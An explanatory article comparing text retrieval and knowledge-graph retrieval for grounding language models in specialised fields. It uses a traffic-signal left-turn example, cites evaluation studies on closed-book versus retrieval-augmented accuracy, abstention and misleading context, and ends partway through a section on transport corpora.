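# Text retrieval and knowledge graphs for grounding language models in specialised domains

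## Text retrieval and knowledge-graph retrieval explained

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token according to patterns learned from a huge body of text. Training stores these patterns in the network's numerical parameters. A model answers *closed-book* when it uses only these parameters. *Grounding* means basing the answer on identifiable outside evidence that a reader can check.

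Systems ground a language model in two main ways. *Text retrieval*, better known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, searches a collection of documents (a *corpus*) for passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's prompt. *Knowledge-graph retrieval* does the same with facts from a network of linked entities. Both matter most in specialised fields, where the answers a model gives without retrieval tend to be weakest.

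### What a model absorbs in training, and why it errs

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times in training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the rate of plausible falsehoods (*hallucinations*) about such patternless facts. After the first stage of training, the rate should be at least the share of these facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so tuning a model to score well on them rewards guessing.

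Much specialised knowledge is like a person's birthday, a specific fact that a language model can't work out from general fluency. For example, a model needs a study's findings to know how much a particular change to a traffic signal reduces one type of crash. In law, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do well on standardised bar exams but often make things up about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

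Researchers disagree about whether missing facts are absent from a model's parameters or stored there but hard to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 Wikipedia facts and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By that test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning (*chain of thought*) they could not recall 25–33% of them when asked in other words. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. By contrast, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts about Arab culture and found that each model left 67–93% of them unknown, depending on the language of the question. Turning on reasoning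 in one of them, Gemma-4-12B, raised the share of known facts in Arabic only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

The models and facts differ, which probably explains most of the gap. The tests differ too. Aijaz and colleagues asked each question without the surrounding article, and some of their "unknown" facts may be stored in the model even though it failed to recall them. The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone building a system, because a passage in the prompt can either supply a missing fact or help the model recall one it has stored.

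### A left-turn problem

Suppose a traffic engineer asks, "Drivers turning left on a flashing yellow arrow keep hitting oncoming cars. Which treatment would help?" A flashing yellow arrow allows a *permissive* turn, in which drivers may turn left after yielding to oncoming traffic. In a *protected* turn, drivers get a green arrow while a red light stops oncoming traffic.

A treatment's *crash modification factor* (CMF) is the number by which engineers multiply the crashes expected at a site without the treatment to estimate how many will occur with it. The CMF Clearinghouse's *About CMFs*, the introduction to a searchable US database of these factors, gives the example of an intersection with 100 angle crashes and 500 rear-end crashes a year. A treatment with a CMF of 0.80 for angle crashes and 1.10 for rear-end crashes should reduce angle crashes to 80 but raise rear-end crashes to 550,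 increasing the yearly total from 600 to 630. A CMF is therefore of little use without its crash type. It is also a long-term estimate from a limited number of study sites, and results elsewhere may differ.

Here are three short passages from an imaginary corpus. The wording is invented, but the factor in passage B is real.

> Passage A, signal manual: A flashing yellow arrow permits a left turn after the driver has yielded. Drivers who misjudge the gap cause left-turn-opposing crashes, in which the turning car collides with an oncoming vehicle going straight.

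> Passage B, treatment guide: Protected phasing gives turning drivers a green arrow while a red light holds opposing traffic. At urban signals, changing from permissive to protected phasing has a CMF of 0.01 for left-turn crashes on the treated approaches.

> Passage C, maintenance schedule: Technicians inspect each flashing yellow arrow in spring and replace dim lamps.

Answering the question requires both passage A and passage B. This makes it a *multi-hop question*, one whose answer needs two or more linked facts.

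### Text retrieval, step by step

The system first cuts every document into *chunks* of a few hundred words or fewer. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) explains that large chunks keep an argument together but include irrelevant material, while small ones are more specific but can split a claim in two. Splitting passage B, for example, would leave the factor in one chunk and the explanation of protected phasing in another. Overlapping neighbouring chunks reduces that risk but makes the index two or three times as large.

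Where a text is cut affects how well search results are ranked. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared 36 cutting methods across six fields. Grouping adjacent paragraphs scored about 0.46 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the first five results were ranked, while cutting at a fixed number of characters scored below 0.25. But that fixed length was only 100 characters, perhaps 17 words, so some of the gap must come from the pieces being so short, and the test is weak evidence about cutting every 250 words.

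Next, an *embedding model* turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The models in the Shaukat test used between 64 and 1,024 numbers per chunk. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and *dense retrieval* ranks the chunks by how close their vectors lie to the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

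cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The dot product q · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers. The question is (0.6, 0.8), passage A is (0.8, 0.6), passage B is (1, 0) and passage C is (0, 1). All four have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product, which is 0.96 for A, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for B. The system then keeps the *top k* chunks. With k = 2, the model receives A and C, the diagnosis and a note about lamps. C ranks above B, the passage with the cure, because C mentions the flashing yellow arrow and B does not. Real systems use a larger k, often 5 or 10, but they also search corpora with thousands of passages like C.

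A *reranker* can repair some of this. Dense retrieval embeds the question and chunk separately, so the system can compute all the chunk vectors in advance, but no model processes the two texts together. A reranker is usually a *cross-encoder*, which takes the question and chunk as one joined input and returns a relevance score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the score, in essence, as s(q, d) = W · h(q, d) + b, where h is the network's summary vector for the joined text and W and b are learned weights. Each pair requires a full pass through the network, so the UK clinical guideline search system described in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) reranks only the best first-stage results. In the left-turn case, a reranker might well lift B above C if B reached the shortlist.

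Off-the-shelf rerankers do not reliably improve retrieval in specialised fields. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a study of retrieval over specialist Greek texts, an unadapted reranker significantly improved results on two of five test sets and had no detectable benefit on two others. On the fifth, the energy set, its estimated effect was negative. Training the reranker on material from the field made it worth using.

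Finally, the system puts the surviving chunks and the question into a prompt, and the model answers. The model has *sufficient context* if the retrieved material contains enough to answer the question, which is true of A and B together but not of A and C. One remedy for insufficient context is *agentic search*, in which the model decides when and what to search over several rounds. After reading A, it could look up treatments for left-turn-opposing crashes and find B.

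The method goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020), which joined a text generator to a searchable index of 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index updates what the system can answer. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time. The generator can also use knowledge stored in its parameters, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it came from the retrieved text.

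### The same answer as a path

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as *triples*: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Entities are the things that the graph is about (a signal, a crash type, sometimes a plain number), and relations are the named links between them. Five triples carry the content of passages A and B:

1. (flashing yellow arrow, permits, permissive left turn)
2. (permissive left turn, can cause, left-turn-opposing crash)
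3. (left-turn-opposing crash, is a type of, left-turn crash)
4. (left-turn crash, has treatment, protected phasing)
5. (protected phasing, has CMF, 0.01)

The tail of each triple is the head of the next, so the triples form a *path* from the engineer's signal to a treatment and its effect. Triple 3 records a step that readers of the passages have to infer.

To answer the question, a system matches its words to entities in the graph and follows the links outward. *SEEK* (2026) describes this retrieval with two settings, the number k of starting entities and the depth h, the number of links to follow from each. The result is a *subgraph*, a small piece of the graph. If the system recognises only "flashing yellow arrow", it must follow five links to reach the factor. If it also matches "hitting oncoming cars" to the left-turn-opposing crash, a depth of 2 reaches protected phasing and a depth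 of 3 reaches the factor. The subgraph grows quickly with depth. If every entity has ten neighbours, three links can lead to a thousand entities. *Path retrieval* looks only for chains of links that lead from the question's entities to a possible answer.

Some questions require combining several paths through a knowledge graph. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)*, give the example of asking which drug treats epithelioid sarcoma and also acts on the product of the EZH2 gene. One path runs from the disease to the drugs that treat it, another runs from the gene product to the drugs that target it, and the answer is any drug that both paths reach.

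A triple has little room for conditions. The CMF Clearinghouse's *CMF / CRF Details* gives protected phasing a factor of 0.01 for left-turn crashes on the treated approaches, and a neighbouring entry gives the same change a factor of 0.94 for crashes of all types. Triple 5 leaves out the crash type, so an engineer who read it alone might expect crashes at the intersection to fall by 99%, when the better estimate is 6%.

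The flashing arrow is an even harder case. In *Safety Evaluation of Flashing Yellow Arrows at Signalized Intersections*, a study for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the arrow had a CMF of 0.548 for left-turn-opposing crashes at 12 intersections where it replaced an ordinary permissive signal. At 18 intersections that had previously had at least one protected phase, the CMF was 1.910. No single triple of the form "flashing yellow arrow, has CMF" can be right for both. The usual solution is to make each study result its own entity, linked to its treatment, crash type, earlier signal and value, but this makes the graph larger and its paths longer.

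### Curated graphs, extracted graphs and the GraphRAG label

Experts build a *curated graph* by hand or derive one from a structured database. The CMF Clearinghouse would be a suitable database. In 2014, FHWA's *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)* reported that it held more than 3,000 factors, with details of crash type and severity and a star rating for research quality. A language model builds an *extracted graph* by recording the entities and relations it finds in a corpus.

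Extraction introduces errors of its own. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) includes a worked example in which a made-up news item reports that Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016 and that NeoChip has recently listed its shares. The extracted relationship has Quantum Systems owning NeoChip from 2016 until the listing, which is a reasonable guess but is not stated in the item.

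Different names for the same entity also cause problems. The system of Edge and colleagues merges two mentions of an entity only if their spelling matches exactly. They consider it resilient to duplicates, because these usually land in the same cluster before the model summarises it. Retrieval that follows a path between entities doesn't have this protection. FHWA's study has "left turn opposite through" where passage A has "left-turn-opposing", and if the two become separate entities, the path is broken.

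Extracting a graph from text also loses facts, and retrieval from the graph cannot return an answer that is missing from it. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to extract graphs from two standard question-answering corpora and found that the graphs contained only about 65% of the answer entities.

Writers use "GraphRAG" loosely, for retrieval from curated graphs, from extracted graphs, and even from trees of summaries that contain no triples. Han, Shomer and colleagues sort the systems that start from text into four families. The last column shows roughly what each family would give a model for the left-turn question.

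| Family | What the system builds | What enters the prompt | Left-turn question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple retrieval | A graph of entities and relations | Triples near the question's entities, sometimes with their source text | The five triples |
| Community summaries | The same kind of graph, plus a written summary of each cluster of linked entities | Summaries, with or without details of single entities | A report on signal phasing and turning crashes, perhaps without the 0.01 |
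| Graph-guided chunk retrieval (such as HippoRAG2) | A graph that links entities to the chunks that mention them | Original chunks | Passages A and B, found through the crash types that connect them |
| Hierarchical summaries (such as RAPTOR) | A tree: clusters of chunks, their summaries, then summaries of those | A mix of chunks and summaries | Passage A and a summary of treatments for turning crashes |

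Triple retrieval works just as well on a curated graph. Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced community summaries to answer questions about a whole corpus, such as "What are the main themes?", which cannot be answered from a few chunks.

### The case for each side

Supporters of text retrieval argue first that it preserves detail. Passage B keeps its conditions (urban signals, left-turn crashes and treated approaches), and nobody had to decide in advance which of them would matter. Indexing also takes less computation, since it needs an embedding model but no language model to read the corpus. On one benchmark corpus, Han, Shomer and colleagues built a text index in 135 seconds, against 7,702 seconds for a triple graph and 5,560 for a graph with community summaries. Once the indexes were built, searching the community summaries took less time than searching the text, although searching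 the triples took about eight times as long.

One argument for graphs is that a text index stores each chunk with no record of how it relates to the others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models*, argue that a text system asked how concept A connects to concept D will tend to fetch passages about A and D and miss those about B and C, the concepts that link them. Passage B dropped out of the top two for much the same reason. A graph stores those connections as links that a program can follow, whatever the wording of the question.

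Supporters of graph retrieval also value being able to check the result. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (2026) describes graph-based retrieval as more interpretable and more precise, but limited by the gaps in its graph. An engineer can check the left-turn path link by link and reject a wrong link, which is harder to do with a paragraph of prose. How useful this is depends on where the links came from. A link in a curated graph can lead back to a study with a quality rating, while a link in an extracted graph is a language model's reading of a sentence. Checking an extracted link means going back to the text, so the graph needs to keep a pointer from every triple to its source chunk. Han, Shomer and colleagues found that neither approach was consistently more accurate. Text retrieval did better on single-fact questions, and the stronger graph methods did better on multi-hop ones.

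## Testing whether the model needs documents

Before choosing between text and graph retrieval, a team should check whether its model needs either. The check requires real questions, each with a reference answer and the passage that supports it, and a basic text search. The result depends on the field as much as on the model, so a model's published score on other questions is a poor substitute.

### Four runs of the same questions

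The team puts every question to the same model four times and changes only the material that comes with it:

1. Nothing (the closed-book run).
2. The chunks that the text search retrieves.
3. The whole document that contains the answer.
4. Only the passage that contains the answer. Researchers call this the *oracle* condition, because it imitates a search engine that never misses.

For the left-turn question, the fourth prompt would include passages A and B but not the note about lamps. The differences between the four scores show where answers go wrong.

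| Gap | What a large gap means |
|---|---|
| Right passage minus closed-book | The documents contain facts that the model can't supply without them |
| Right passage minus retrieved chunks | The search misses the passage or buries it among others |
| Right passage minus whole document | The model overlooks the passage in a long text |
| Retrieved chunks minus closed-book | The search improves the answers overall (a negative gap means it makes them worse) |
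| Perfect score minus right passage | The model misreads the passage, or the reference answer is faulty |

If handing over the right passage barely raises the score, a better search engine won't help much either, and the team can stop there.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, ran these four conditions on five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Xia expresses each score as a share of the possible gain:

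share recovered = (score − closed-book score) / (right-passage score − closed-book score)

On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.241 closed-book, 0.590 with retrieved chunks, 0.733 with the full text and 0.767 with the right passages. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the reference answer. Retrieved chunks therefore gave 66% of the improvement that the right passages gave over closed-book, and the full text gave 94%. Retrieved chunks can also score higher than the right passage. On Xia's synthetic questions, the same model scored 0.975 with retrieved chunks and 0.903 with the right passage, perhaps because neighbouring sentences helped.

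Supplying the right passage can greatly improve the answers of even strong models. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of questions whose answers are lists of facts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 out of 100 closed-book and 84.7 with the source page in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini closed-book but above it with the page. A team that plans to use retrieval should therefore compare models with the right passage in the prompt, since closed-book scores mostly measure recall from training.

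When the search loses much of the possible gain, narrower tests can show where. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) restricts the search first to the right company filing, then to the right pages within it. If the score rises sharply with the first restriction, the search had been picking the wrong documents. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sorted 832 wrong answers from one system by the stage that caused them. Chunking accounted for 30%, retrieval for 32%, reranking for 7% and the model's own answer for 33%. These shares are rough, because their automatic classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage only 58% of the time. After they cut the text at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model, the number of wrong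 answers fell to 534.

The number of questions limits how small a gap the test can detect. With 70 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Comparing two runs question by question is usually more sensitive, because both runs include the same easy and hard questions.

### The break-even rule

A search that often finds the right passage can still lower accuracy overall, because irrelevant passages sometimes draw the model away from an answer that it would have got right alone. Four numbers decide whether retrieval pays:

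- a, accuracy when the retrieved chunks give sufficient context
- b, accuracy when they do not
- c, closed-book accuracy
- s, the share of questions with sufficient context

Accuracy with retrieval is the average of a and b, weighted by how often each case occurs. Retrieval helps when that average exceeds c:

s·a + (1 − s)·b > c

s·(a − b) > c − b

s > (c − b) / (a − b)

The last step assumes that a is larger than b. Suppose a = 0.85 and b = 0.45. Retrieval improves the accuracy of a model with c = 0.60 if s is above 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, so a search that supplies sufficient context for two questions in five is enough. For a model with c = 0.80, s must be above 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. If s = 0.6, accuracy with retrieval is 0.69, which is 9 points better than the weaker model alone and 11 points worse than the stronger model alone. A stronger model therefore gains less from the same search engine.

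The rule assumes that c is the same for questions with sufficient context and questions without it. This is probably false. Widely documented facts are easier both to remember and to find, so c will tend to be higher where the context is sufficient. The comparison for the whole set is still correct if c is the average over all the questions. But the rule is a poor guide to how much a better search would add, since the newly covered questions may be harder ones on which the model scores below 0.85.

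The worked example also keeps a and b fixed while c rises, but a stronger model usually reads documents better too. If the stronger model had a = 0.95 and b = 0.65, its threshold would fall from 0.875 to 0.50. So a team needs to remeasure all four numbers for each model it considers.

A test on nuclear fusion fits the rule. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress fuel until it ignites. Retrieval raised the score of the open model Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5 out of 100. GPT-5.4's score rose from 63.2 to 63.9, a difference within the noise.

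GPT-5.4 still needs documents for some questions. *CORTEX* (2026) tested eight frontier models on questions that link two documents. GPT-5.4 did best without documents, but it answered only 47.2% of the "bridge" questions correctly that way, compared with 96.1% when both documents were in the prompt. Half of the fusion questions ask for a calculation or a derivation, and a passage helps less with those than with questions that require a fact the model doesn't know.

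A team has to measure s to apply the rule. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, count context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer, even a wrong one. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Applying this definition doesn't require the correct answer, so a language model can do the labelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues also found that 55% of their sample from Musique, another multi-hop benchmark, lacked sufficient context even though the benchmark supplies the passages. That would make s 0.45, which is above the 0.375 threshold but far below 0.875.

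### A test on construction inspection

Samsami and Sayed (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*, ran three of the four conditions on documents that inspectors use on US road and bridge projects. They gave the same questions to the same models with and without documents. Earlier studies in this field had usually compared a retrieval system built on one model with other models that had no documents, so either the model or the documents could explain a difference in results.

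Samsami and Sayed wrote ten questions for each of seven public documents from the Connecticut Department of Transportation, FHWA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. They checked all 70 reference answers against the source pages. Sixty-six of the questions ask for something the document states outright, such as how far scaffold planks must overlap. In June and July 2026, they put the questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small and mid-tier models they chose because agencies could afford to run them widely.

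For the retrieval condition, they cut each document into chunks of up to 700 characters with an overlap of 300 and gave the model the five chunks closest to the question. They searched only the document that contained the answer. For the whole-document condition, they put that document's full text in the prompt. They left out Connecticut's 247-page testing manual, which came to about 175,000 tokens, so this condition covers 60 questions.

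Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, clarity and terminology, with accuracy counting for half the total. A licensed engineer also graded 75 answers without knowing which model or condition had produced them. The two sets of grades had a rank correlation of 0.77, and Claude's grades were 0.41 points lower on average.

| Model | Closed-book | Retrieved chunks | Whole document (60 questions) |
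|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.64 | 4.12 | 4.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.74 | 4.17 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.64 | 3.95 | 4.22 |

Access to documents affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. Between 56% and 64% of closed-book answers received an accuracy grade of 1 or 2, which Samsami and Sayed treat as factually unacceptable. Retrieval cut that share to 7% for Claude, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for Gemini.

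The last column overstates the advantage of whole documents because it excludes the manual, the hardest document for retrieval. On the 60 questions that both conditions cover, whole documents scored higher by 0.17 points for Claude, 0.11 for GPT-4o mini and 0.15 for Gemini, and only the difference for Claude was statistically significant. These small gains required increasing the context from about 900 tokens to about 31,000.

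The averages for each document, taken over the three models, show where retrieval helped most:

| Document | Closed-book | Retrieved chunks | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall-protection drawings for one Connecticut bridge | 1.70 | 4.07 | 4.45 |
| Connecticut testing manual | 1.83 | 3.25 | not run |
| FHWA guide to traffic-sign sheeting | 2.30 | 4.43 | 4.38 |
| OSHA scaffold guide | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.94 |
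| Asphalt specification for one Connecticut project | 2.80 | 4.29 | 4.37 |
| OSHA construction digest | 3.49 | 4.04 | 4.32 |
| OSHA fall-protection test | 3.82 | 4.61 | 4.71 |

Samsami and Sayed report a correlation of −0.83 between a document's closed-book score and its gain from retrieval. Some of that correlation arises because a document that starts low has more room to rise. But we should also expect this pattern because OSHA's safety rules appear many times in models' training data, while the drawings for one bridge in Connecticut probably don't appear at all.

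One question asks for the diameter of the tie-off cable used for fall protection, which the drawings give as 3/8 inch. Without the drawings, Claude answered 5/8 inch and attributed the figure to national standards. With retrieved chunks, all three models answered correctly. Another question asks for the name of the engineer on the second drawing. Gemini answered correctly with the whole document but not with retrieved chunks, which did not include the name.

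Questions like the one about the engineer, which nobody could answer without seeing the drawings, exaggerate the need for documents. All three models declined to answer the engineer question closed-book, and each received a 1, the same grade as Claude's invented cable diameter. Samsami and Sayed write that closed-book models rarely declined, yet at least four of the nine closed-book answers they print are refusals. The study doesn't show how often the models misled the inspector and how often they merely failed to help.

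The design has two other gaps. It searches only the right document, which makes retrieval easier than it would be across an agency's whole library. It also has no run in which the model is given the right passage, so we can't tell whether the low score of 3.25 on the testing manual comes from the search or from how the model reads a document full of cross-references.

Samsami and Sayed advise agencies against using ungrounded chatbots for specification questions, however capable the model. I agree for project drawings and state procedures, but for OSHA's published rules the advice goes beyond their evidence, because they tested no frontier model.

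### Putting the whole document in the prompt

Supplying whole documents removes the search step and its errors, and document length is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* that GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million tokens, about six times the length of the Connecticut manual.

On 162 expert-checked safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a collaborative robot, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals in the prompt and 65.4% with retrieved passages. Using the full manuals raised the average cost of a question 26-fold, from 0.45 cents to 11.8 cents. That is about $1.50 for each additional correct answer, which seems cheap if a wrong answer about an emergency stop could injure someone. Response times did not differ significantly.

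Hamilton and colleagues tested the difference with McNemar's test, which suits the four-run procedure because it ignores cases where both methods were right or both were wrong. Only the whole-manual method was right in 52 cases, and only retrieval in 27. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The 324 cases are 162 questions asked of two similar models, which makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is.

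The gap is wider when an answer depends on several facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used 50 questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten retrieved chunks included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from those chunks, and 86% when the prompt contained every needed article plus 20 unrelated ones.

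The second prompt had a large advantage because someone had already made sure it contained the right articles. A team with thousands of documents would need a search to find the right ones. Banerjee and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which both methods drew on the same 11 research papers. The long prompt still scored higher with all five models, but by only 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test had just 38 questions.

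Smaller models can miss the answer in a long text. On Xia's synthetic questions, three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.51 and 0.54 with the full text and between 0.85 and 0.99 with retrieved chunks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly when Banerjee and colleagues inserted pairs of facts into texts of up to a million characters. The tasks differ, but a team that wants to run a small model on its own computers should check how well it answers from whole documents before giving up on search.

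### Insufficient and misleading passages

A model should usually abstain when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues found that 2024 models often gave a wrong answer instead, and that adding passages made them less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, though, because the models still got 35–62% of such questions right. Sometimes they remembered the missing fact, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes/no question. The b of 0.45 in the worked example is therefore realistic for models of that generation. Joren and colleagues did better by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by 2–10%.

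These models are now old, but *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models still abstain poorly on questions that leave out necessary information. A model may recognise the omission in its reasoning and still give a definite answer.

Passages can also answer only half of a question. Passages A and C, for example, explain the left-turn crashes but offer no treatment. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of partly covered questions, points out that earlier tests score one answer per question. A team could instead grade the diagnosis and the treatment separately.

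A passage that supports a wrong answer is harder to deal with than a missing one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave the same questions to three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with four kinds of context, always five passages long:

- *Supportive*: every passage comes from the correct evidence.
- *Degraded*: two of the five are related passages without the answer.
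- *Missing*: none of the five contains the answer.
- *Misleading*: one passage names the wrong person, date or place, and the other four don't contain the answer.

Setiawan told the models to abstain if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence, and 63% of these answers repeated the planted error. The instruction depends on whether the passages contain an answer, and a misleading passage does contain one. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first only lowered the share of questions they answered with misleading evidence to 37.8%.

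Setiawan also had the models answer closed-book and abstain if that answer disagreed with the one they gave with documents. That cut the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of questions with supportive evidence they answered from 79.3% to 33.4%. With models this small, the closed-book answer is too unreliable to serve as a check. The figures may not hold for frontier models, which Setiawan did not test.

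Setiawan's models abstained almost every time evidence was missing, which seems to conflict with what Joren and colleagues found. The different set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Setiawan's models had to use only the passages and mark every reply as "answer" or "abstain", while Joren and colleagues used a basic chain-of-thought prompt.

However, strict instructions can stop models from giving correct answers. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on 959 questions. In one condition, the misleading context did not settle the question, so a model relying on it alone should have abstained. Instructing the models to rely only on the context raised abstention from 12.2% to 77.9% and roughly halved how often they chose the planted wrong answer, from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models had been getting them right from memory. Banerjee and colleagues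 saw a similar effect in frontier models told to say when the context held no answer. On the research papers, these models refused 24–40% of answerable questions when they depended on retrieval, and 13–18% when they had the full papers.

Abstention also changes the break-even calculation. If a model abstains whenever its context is insufficient, b is zero and the threshold becomes c/a. For the weaker model in the worked example, this raises the threshold from 0.375 to 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71. With s = 0.6, retrieval would no longer be worthwhile under the rule.

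But under the rule, an abstention counts as no better than a wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, the closed-book model gets 60 right and, if it never abstains, 40 wrong. With retrieval, it gets 51 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. An engineer choosing a signal treatment could reasonably prefer the second system, so the team should record every answer in the four runs as right, wrong or abstained.

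## Finding texts and data on traffic safety

Comparing a model's answers with and without documents requires questions that people in the field ask and documents that contain the answers. For traffic safety in the United States, good test questions are scarce, but documents are plentiful and many are free. Researchers who build language models for transport have nonetheless repeatedly written that the data they need doesn't exist.

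### Auditing a field's texts

A team can find out whether a field has usable texts by asking six questions:

1. Does the material exist? The team should list the documents that a practitioner would open, which is usually more productive than looking for a ready-made dataset.
2. May the team reuse it? A free download doesn't include permission to copy the text into a database and show it to users. Works of the US federal government carry no copyright in the US, but state documents often do. Caltrans' *Highway Safety Manual 2nd Edition (HSM2) Implementation* (2026), a short project note from California's transport department, is free to download and marked "All rights reserved".
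3. Can a program read it? A database export is easiest, followed by a PDF with selectable text. Tables and scanned drawings need checking by hand.
4. Is it current? The team should record each document's edition and remove superseded ones, or the search may return both.
5. Which jurisdiction does it cover? A rule from another state or country can look like a perfect match for the question.
6. What share of real questions does it answer?

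To answer the last question, the team collects 50 to 100 questions from emails, help-desk logs or project files before choosing any documents. A specialist then looks for a passage that answers each one. The share of questions with such a passage is the corpus's *coverage*. Questions written from the documents, like Samsami and Sayed's 70 inspection questions, can't measure coverage because their answers are already in the documents.

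The share of questions for which the search supplies sufficient context, s, cannot exceed the share that the documents cover. If the documents cover 70% of questions and the search finds the right passages for 85% of those, s is about 0.60. In the earlier break-even example, retrieval helped the stronger model only if s was above 0.875. With 80% coverage, no search engine could reach that figure, so the team would have to add documents or do without retrieval. Estimates of coverage from small samples are rough. At 70% coverage, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 questions and 9 with 100.

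### Documents, instruction pairs, test questions and crash records

Claims that a field "has no data" often run together four kinds of material.

| Material | Example | Use | Supply for US traffic safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to search | A manual's chapter on left-turn signals | Retrieval | Plentiful, often free |
| Instruction pairs | A question with a model answer | Tuning, which means further training on examples | Easy to generate, uneven in quality |
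| Test questions | A question whose answer the team keeps from the model | Measuring accuracy | Scarce, especially with a source passage attached |
| Crash records | One row of coded facts per crash, sometimes with the officer's written account | Counting crashes and diagnosing a site | Coded records plentiful, written accounts restricted |

A retrieval system needs documents and test questions, but no instruction pairs. Crash records can't replace the documents, because each record describes one crash. Even a thousand records don't give a model an estimate of how a protected left turn would affect crashes. That estimate, a crash modification factor (CMF), comes from a study that compares crashes across many sites or periods.

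### The claim that no transport corpus exists

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) wrote in *TransGPT* that there was no large dataset for transport, and gathered 97.6 million tokens of Chinese text from engineering documents, theses, exam materials and industry reports. That is roughly 560 times the length of the 247-page Connecticut testing manual. The texts already existed in government departments, libraries and companies, but nobody had compiled them into a dataset for tuning a model.

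Wang and colleagues turned the text into instruction pairs automatically. They cut it into chunks and had the language model Qwen-14B-chat write questions about each chunk and answer them from it. After filtering, they had about 156,000 pairs, which they used to tune ChatGLM2, a model with 6 billion parameters.

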